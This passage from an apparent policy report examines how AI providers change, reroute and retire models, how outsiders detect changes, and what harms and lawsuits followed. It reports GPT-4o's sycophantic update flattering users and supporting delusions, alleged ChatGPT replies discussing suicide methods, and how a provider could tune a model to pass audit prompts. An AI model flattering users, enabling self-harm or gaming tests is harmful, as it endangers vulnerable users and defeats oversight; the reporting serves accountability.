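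When such a system judges applicants, the outcome could depend on when they apply. Two founders with equivalent degrees and the same pitch could get different offers because the provider changed the model between their applications. The fund might not know about the change either, since Facchini found no contract that required a provider to announce one. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but by the end of a year, three of the models in this experiment were no longer available to retest.

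The profiles were invented and no fund used the results, so the experiment doesn't show that any real founder lost money. A preference for elite degrees isn't necessarily unfair, and Facchini doesn't argue that it is. The 2025 audit's finding about which group the models favoured still held, but the audit was a poor guide to how much they favoured that group, or to whether the preference affected the decision to invest or the amount invested.

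### How much notice do customers get before a model retires?

Facchini also compared what companies promised about retiring models with what they did. The stated minimums for generally available models ranged from nothing to six months.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, due to shut down on January 14, 2027 |
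| Mistral | Six months | Three months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | Three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice required by their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Google gave more notice than either without promising a minimum, so having a written minimum didn't reliably indicate how much notice customers got.

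None of the public contracts guarantees these minimums or promises that a particular model will stay available. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. Facchini was the only person who coded the documents, with help from a language model, but published the list of passages so others can check the coding.

Customers can sometimes get longer support by buying the same model elsewhere. GitHub (2026) promised business customers of its coding assistant that GPT-5.3-Codex would stay available for a year, until February 4, 2027. OpenAI removed the model from its coding tool, Codex, for ChatGPT subscribers in June 2026. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, one subscriber complained of getting no notice, while another recalled emails about a planned retirement but not such a sudden one.

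A model's retirement date can also differ between its developer and a cloud provider. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Customers who need time to repeat an audit therefore have to check the retirement date with the company that serves their requests.

### A cheap test for a changed model

Few customers can afford to repeat an audit every week. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that uses only a model's answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a score. At a setting called temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest score, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But on a few prompts, two tokens tie for the highest score, and the first token varies between them. Even a tiny change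 to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

Suppose a prompt makes a model answer "red" half the time and "blue" the other half. A researcher records both answers, then comes back a month later and sends the prompt three more times. If the model answers "red" all three times, the tie may have broken. But an unchanged model would also give three identical answers a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time:

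- Three repeats: 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%
- Ten repeats: 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = about 0.2%

Using more prompts also reduces false alarms. With five such prompts, the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to every one is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts and three repeats, but they average the differences across the prompts rather than requiring every tie to break.

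Hourly checks with the new method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest competing method that also relied only on the model's answers cost $67 and was slightly less accurate. In laboratory tests, the new method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. It could usually detect a change after one extra step of training.

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a completely different one. Changelog entries may explain two more. The researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, which filters out chance results but would miss a provider that switched models for an afternoon.

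The method doesn't work on every service. The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they searched, most of which were cheap to use. For two services, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token. An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. New hardware might break a tie without making the answers any worse, so a customer would still need to test the model on real work.

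Partial changes are harder to catch. A provider might send only one request in ten to a different model, perhaps to save money at busy times. In experiments in *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test using 200 requests detected this between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. At the test's highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, an auditor checking 100 unchanged services would wrongly suspect about seven.

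Outsiders can detect changes more easily when a developer publishes the weights, because they can run the original model and compare its answers with those of a hosted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this with Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 hosted versions differed from the original. Outsiders can't make this comparison for OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

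Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider could also defeat outside tests by recognising the test prompts and tuning a new model to answer them as the old one did. They propose instead running models on secure hardware that signs each response with a record of the configuration behind it. Any change would then alter the record, but the provider would have to agree to install an expensive system and set it up honestly.

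### Rerouting that users noticed

Users have sometimes noticed a different model without running any statistical test. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reece (2025), who welcomed the plan, quoted OpenAI as saying this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected".

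Later that month, paying subscribers complained that ChatGPT was replacing the model they had chosen. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't clear when a switch happened. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user wrote that the screen still showed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had replaced it.

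Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 28 that OpenAI was testing the routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the switches were temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that he described a wider scope than before, covering any "sensitive or emotional topics".

OpenAI had a good reason to treat these conversations differently, and it had announced the general plan. But users who relied on that announcement would have expected switches only in a crisis. Users also had to suspect a switch and ask about it at the right moment, because the next message might go back to the original model.

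The second case involved GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model in the dispute over how OpenAI had interpreted its safety framework. On February 12, 2026, a subscriber noticed that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, saw that GPT-5.2 was answering instead, and posted the evidence in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

The log entry is much better evidence than the change in speed. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that heavy demand was the cause. Without the log, the subscriber couldn't have ruled out heavy demand as the explanation.

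The switch fits OpenAI's practice of sending requests that looked like security work to GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that this sometimes affected legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At the time, only an early test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other coding tools within days. Developers who used the API were to get an error message instead, according to a policy quoted in the forum thread. This would interrupt their work, but they would know that something had happened.

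OpenAI first applied these checks to whole accounts, so one suspicious task could also move a developer's unrelated work to the older model. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, but according to a later comment under the subscriber's post, the rerouting returned even after verification. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

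## What has happened to users after a change?

A switch to a different model often only annoys users, but after some changes users have lost work, money or something they experienced as a relationship. Showing that a change caused a harm requires knowing when the change reached users and what would have happened without it. The company can best establish this because it can reverse a change and observe the result. Outside researchers mostly compare what people wrote online before and after. In the weakest cases, almost the only evidence is that the harm came after the change.

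### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

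OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

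Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. The company released the update anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was particularly poor evidence because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

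By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected users to notice little difference. Someone who suddenly got warm praise for a business plan therefore had no reason to suspect that the model had changed. OpenAI promised afterwards to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if its metrics were good.

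The evidence that the update caused the flattery is very strong, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and withdrew the update. There is much less evidence about harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad outcome could have affected many people within days. But OpenAI's longer account does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice.

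### Degraded answers and lost access at work

Anthropic traced the drop in Claude's quality in 2025 to three bugs that overlapped in August and early September. The bugs were accidents, but they affected customers much as a bad update would. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so one user might get poor answers repeatedly while another noticed nothing. Anthropic found that about 30% of its coding tool's users in that period had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

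Users complained about a decline in Claude's quality before Anthropic understood the problem. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with heavy demand. It couldn't have warned anyone about bugs it hadn't found, but acknowledging the problem earlier might have saved programmers from looking for faults in their own work.

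Customers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the June 2026 shutdown could at least be sure of the cause. The shutdown was probably far less disruptive than it would have been six months later, because Fable 5 was so new that few businesses could have built much around it.

### When Replika's companions changed

The best outside evidence about harm comes from Replika, an app in which people create an AI companion to talk to as a friend or partner. In February 2023, its parent company, Luka, removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers. Companions that had joined in now replied, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event that affects people at a known time without researchers arranging it.

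On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It responded by tightening its age checks, but it also removed its erotic roleplay feature in every country without telling users.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the mood of each post and compared posts from before and after February 3.

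| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with signs of mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts that were negative rose by about 11 percentage points after the removal. To check whether people might simply be gloomier in February or complain about every update, the researchers compared this rise with two other periods. The share fell by about one point over the same weeks of 2022, and by about four points after a different Replika update in June 2023.

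The removal is therefore by far the most likely cause of the anger. The evidence on mental health is weaker because so few posts mentioned it, and the software searched for phrases such as "I feel alone", which don't necessarily indicate illness. The researchers also examined 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. In 34, the writer explicitly described a mental health struggle, and in 32, the writer blamed changes to their Replika.

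The dividing date is also approximate. The blogger giovanh (2023) wrote that Replika began filtering conversations in January, and that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, confirmed on February 12 that the filters were "here to stay". If some users lost the feature before the dividing date, the "before" posts include some from people who were already unhappy, and the study may understate the effect.

People who post about Replika are also unusually attached to it, so most customers may have cared much less about the change. In a separate survey of 101 users from the same kind of community, participants rated their relationship with Replika as closer than their relationship with a close friend, and only their relationship with a close family member scored higher.

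Because the Reddit comparison couldn't prove causation, De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. They asked some participants to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested, and others to imagine that nothing had changed. On a 100-point scale of mourning, the first group averaged 51 and the second 8. When participants imagined a cold companion but could also imagine going back to the old one, the average was 39. Participants were reacting to an imagined update, so a real loss might feel better or worse.

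Even an improvement could upset people. In another experiment, participants imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and had fallen in love with over 600 of them. The participants agreed that the companion was technically more capable, but their mourning score was 40, compared with 14 for those whose companion hadn't changed.

On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 restore their original companions. Some of them had spent those weeks not knowing why their companion had changed or whether the change was permanent.

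### Losing GPT-4o twice

Some people had also become attached to GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion app. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. After several days of protest, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

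The second removal was more orderly. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and preferred the way GPT-4o talked. By January only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Even 0.1% of 500 million users would be half a million people, and the figure probably understates demand because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

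*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first removal. About 13% described depending on the model for work or similar tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". More than half the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

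Lai also found that the way OpenAI made the change may have turned private disappointment into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% did. But 31 posts are very few, and the whole sample came from only 381 accounts. An angry writer may also use both kinds of language without one leading to the other.

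Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the percentages are approximate. The posts came from people who joined a campaign, and they posted about ten times each on average.

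These studies clearly show that some users were distressed and blamed the removal. They don't show how common the distress was, how long it lasted, or whether the replacements were worse. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study designed to test such complaints, found no earlier published work that had measured them.

People with some technical skill could still use a slightly different version of GPT-4o through the API. According to Wu, on February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that subscribers were used to.

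### Did OpenAI relax its rules before Adam Raine's death?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. On October 22, the family amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025).

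The allegation in Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns OpenAI's Model Spec and the guidelines that came before it. These documents are public, so anyone can compare their wording with the family's description.

| Date | What the family alleges | What the guidelines contain |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | A refusal for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
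| May 8, 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal and told the model to stay in the conversation | An instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", together with instructions to encourage people to seek support and to give crisis resources |
| February 12, 2025 | OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content | No mention of self-harm in that list, but a separate rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

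The family is right that the guidelines changed, but it overstates how much. The 2022 rule covered requests for certain content, and someone who confides that they feel hopeless isn't necessarily requesting any. OpenAI (2025) put the ban on encouraging self-harm among the highest-ranking rules in its February 2025 guidelines. In one example in those guidelines, a user asks about methods of suicide, and the model must decline and direct the person to help.

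The instruction to stay in the conversation is more serious. OpenAI presumably thought a suicidal person could feel rejected if the chatbot changed the subject. The family argues that the instruction kept their son talking to a machine when he needed a person. Some clinicians seem to share part of that concern. In September 2025, a group of them recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by telling the user that it isn't human and referring them to someone who can help.

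Connecting the new wording to ChatGPT's behavior is harder. OpenAI wrote in its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the May 2024 guidelines, that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used in training. The publication date is therefore not the date ChatGPT changed.

The family also points to timing. Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and the February revision came between the two. But by the family's account, he had written about suicide the previous autumn, and ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January. The late April update that made ChatGPT more flattering can't have contributed, because OpenAI released it after his death.

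A failure to follow the new rules may also explain the replies quoted in the complaint better than the change in the rules' wording. The family says that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods and offered to draft a note, although the February guidelines forbade the model to enable self-harm. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's later tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single questions, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. OpenAI could still be responsible for a product that didn't follow the company's rules, but that would be a different failure from deliberately relaxing them.

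OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics of the amended complaint, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In its court filing that November, the company denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use.

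No court had ruled on either account at that point. The family has asked for a jury trial. Its lawyers told TIME that the amendment changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk and disregarded it, and the published guidelines alone don't prove that.

### Changes that protected users

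OpenAI has since tightened how its models handle conversations involving self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance, in an update it developed with clinicians and described in October 2025. Experts found 52% fewer undesired responses on suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

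These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation, which used deliberately difficult prompts. They are good evidence that the answers improved, but they don't measure how many people suffered less harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% to 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations related to mental health emergencies. Among 500 million users, that would be 350,000 to 750,000 people a week, so even a modest improvement could matter a lot.

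OpenAI also wrote separate principles for users under 18, which guide its models to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play and body image, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI had already applied similar protections when users gave an age under 18 at sign-up or when parents used parental controls. A teenager who enters a false age and whose parents don't use the controls could miss these protections. Stricter age checks would reach more teenagers but would also require many adults to provide proof of age.

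Adults have had other problems. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that tighter restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", and that OpenAI would relax most of them. About 8% of the posts Wu could analyse were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar adjustments, often with complaints that the model had become more rigid. The subscribers who found that ChatGPT switched models in emotional conversations were objecting to one such measure.

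A company can reasonably accept many complaints about stiff answers if those answers keep people in crisis from getting dangerous advice. Replika's adult customers were harmed more than that when they lost the feature. The Italian regulator was worried about minors, and the company could have kept the feature for adults whose age it had verified. But that would have taken longer to build, which matters when a company has 20 days to comply.

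A change can hurt the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage emotional reliance. The users who relied most on GPT-4o had the most to gain from a healthier replacement, but they were also likely to suffer most from suddenly losing GPT-4o.

### Was it the change or the lack of notice?

No study has compared users who got a warning with similar users who didn't, so the effect of a change is hard to separate from the effect of not being warned about it. The closest comparison is between GPT-4o's two removals, the first without notice and the second with two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around the second removal. This suggests that users still felt the loss when they had notice, though by then the campaign had been organising for months and OpenAI wasn't going to reverse its decision so quickly again.

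The worst harms seem to have come mainly from what the models did or stopped doing. A warning about the April 2025 update would have helped some people discount the flattery, but a person in a delusional state might have ignored it. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to Raine's death, advance notice of a revised guideline would probably not have prevented it. OpenAI published both revisions, and few parents would have read them. In the post announcing one of them, OpenAI said it wouldn't blog about every later update.

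Lack of notice caused more of the harm when people depended on a model for work. A business with a month's warning can test a replacement, rewrite its prompts and finish urgent jobs first. Notice also helps people decide what to buy. A Replika lifetime subscription cost $299.99, and someone who bought one for the role-play feature in January 2023 might not have done so if the company had already announced that it would remove the feature.

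Warning and explanation can make a loss less bewildering for attached users. One user in Lai's study wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to GPT-4o, which two weeks' notice would have provided. But many attached users wanted to keep the old model, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter. Keeping an old version available costs money, and when that version is unsafe, as the flattering GPT-4o was, it would also continue to put users at risk.

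## Who can hold companies to account?

Users who lose a model, a companion or an account can complain or cancel, but they usually can't make the company explain who made the decision or why. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone who can get the facts, question the people responsible and impose consequences. Regulators, courts, boards, outside evaluators and employees each have some of these powers over AI companies, but the people who are best informed about a decision often have the least power to act on it.

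### What the AI safety laws cover

The European Union and three US states have given legal force to safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and following a Code of Practice is a recognised way to comply. A company that signs the code must keep a changelog for its framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Under the Act, EU officials can request documents, evaluate a model themselves, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw it.

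The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes it as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework. A developer is large if it has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law doesn't define this term, so the company first judges whether a change counts.

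Zhu notes that neither California nor the EU requires a company to identify each changed commitment when it explains a policy change. A company could comply by giving several paragraphs of sincere reasons without listing the commitments it had dropped.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure from California's 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules. The office will assess developers and publish a report each year, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). California relies on existing agencies instead, and its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports while its attorney general brings lawsuits.

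| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | The new financial services office |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

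Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, and until then no state will require a company to let an outsider check whether it followed its own framework.

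The state fines are small. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. An EU fine for a company with that revenue could reach $600 million. A state lawsuit could still hurt a company that markets itself as safe, because the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

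### Which decisions fall outside the laws?

These laws concentrate on catastrophic risk and barely cover everyday decisions about customers, though they do include some requirements about usage policies. In California, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's reports must also list restrictions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But rewriting a usage policy between releases doesn't by itself require a new report. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document their acceptable use policies, mainly for regulators and for businesses that build on the models.

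A private exception isn't "generally applicable", so a developer needn't mention it in the report California requires. The exception could still break the law if it undermined the developer's framework. For example, if the framework relied on biology classifiers to keep a dangerous model safe, and an executive switched them off for a favoured customer without any vetting, the developer would have failed to comply with its framework. If the framework allows vetted access, as OpenAI's does, an ordinary approval would cause no such problem.

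The Californian, New York and European rules don't require a company to give notice or reasons when it stops serving a country. A Russian subscriber who failed Anthropic's identity check couldn't use any of them to get an explanation.

California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet, and New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose a month after SB 53 came into force. OpenAI read its framework as requiring fewer safeguards than critics thought it did. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release. Afterwards, California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide, if the disputed framework was the one OpenAI used to comply with the law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the critics couldn't have done this themselves.

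### Two frameworks at Anthropic

A company that must by law follow its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply, so that policy remained voluntary. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which left more to its discretion than the detailed policy did. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

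When Anthropic announced the new framework in December 2025, it said the voluntary policy would continue to reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This is reasonable, because if a company could be sued whenever an ambitious promise proved unworkable, its lawyers would advise it to make only promises it could easily keep. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance.

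Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy two months later. SB 53 would have allowed that change even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, so the arrangement matters less here than it might seem. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version with a justification, and it published a long explanation anyway. The law would have made a difference if Anthropic had kept the promise in writing and then broken it.

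The voluntary policy also has some indirect legal force. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could break the law by claiming to follow its policy while ignoring it. Consumer protection laws could also apply to such a claim. A company can avoid both legal risks by loosening its policy first and disclosing the change.

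Zhu found that the compliance framework is also harder to check than the voluntary policy in one respect. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and itemises the changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts, so readers cannot confirm what Anthropic says it changed.

Thin frameworks could also make audits less useful. Gallagher expects that an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its compliance framework would probably find no violation, since the document was "designed to be easy to pass". Gallagher is inferring Anthropic's motive, but a vague promise is hard to break whatever the company intended. Illinois's audits will have the same problem if they only check whether companies followed their own frameworks.

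### States turn to consumer law

The largest government challenge to an AI company's safety claims in 2026 relied on long-standing consumer protection laws. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests its models. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Texas later filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

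Consumer law applies quite well to broken safety promises. A state has to prove only that OpenAI treated consumers unfairly or told them something misleading, not that it violated a rule about AI. If OpenAI assures parents that a product is safe for teenagers while its staff know otherwise, that assurance can violate consumer law.

Florida had sued first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as well as the company, and three of its allegations concern safety reviews that he allegedly misrepresented or cut short:

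- In December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. When directors asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of them.
- In 2023, he told the company's president that a model didn't need a safety review, citing legal advice. OpenAI's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
- In 2024, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and compressed months of testing into a week. Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

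If these allegations are true, one executive repeatedly got around reviews that were supposed to limit him. But Florida still has to prove the allegations in its complaint, and it took much of the account from press reports, particularly a long New Yorker article from April 2026.

Courts can find out more than reporters because they can order a company to hand over internal emails and make executives answer questions under oath. Some of the complaint's evidence came from earlier litigation, including testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, that the board "did not have a high confidence at all" in the information it received. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also revealed contract terms that neither side had published.

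Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a hundred violations would match California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court treated each misled user as a separate violation, the penalties could total billions of dollars, though a court might well count far fewer violations.

On September 28, Florida also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also wants to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly supported slowing down and have "asked the government to tie them to the mast." Earlier that month, a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back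 to state court*). If the state judge grants the order, the court would have to decide which guardrails are adequate for some of the world's most advanced models, with little experience to draw on.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune adds that all of the eight states' allegations may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. That timing would help OpenAI argue against new safeguards, but it wouldn't excuse any earlier deception. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

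In private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't legally a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If Florida's courts agreed, the state would struggle to win its defective design claims. Its misleading marketing claims could survive, because companies can also deceive people about services.

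Cases like these often end in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. A similar deal with OpenAI could change the product faster than years of appeals would, but it could also leave the public without a finding on whether Altman overruled the safety staff.

A coalition of 15 states had already demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A separate group of states was examining how ChatGPT affects young users (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). A company can answer a letter as briefly as it likes, but it risks punishment if it ignores a court order.

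### When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive

A board can question its executives without a court order, and it can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, because he had not been candid with it. Three days later, Microsoft hired him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. On November 21, he returned as chief executive with a largely new board.

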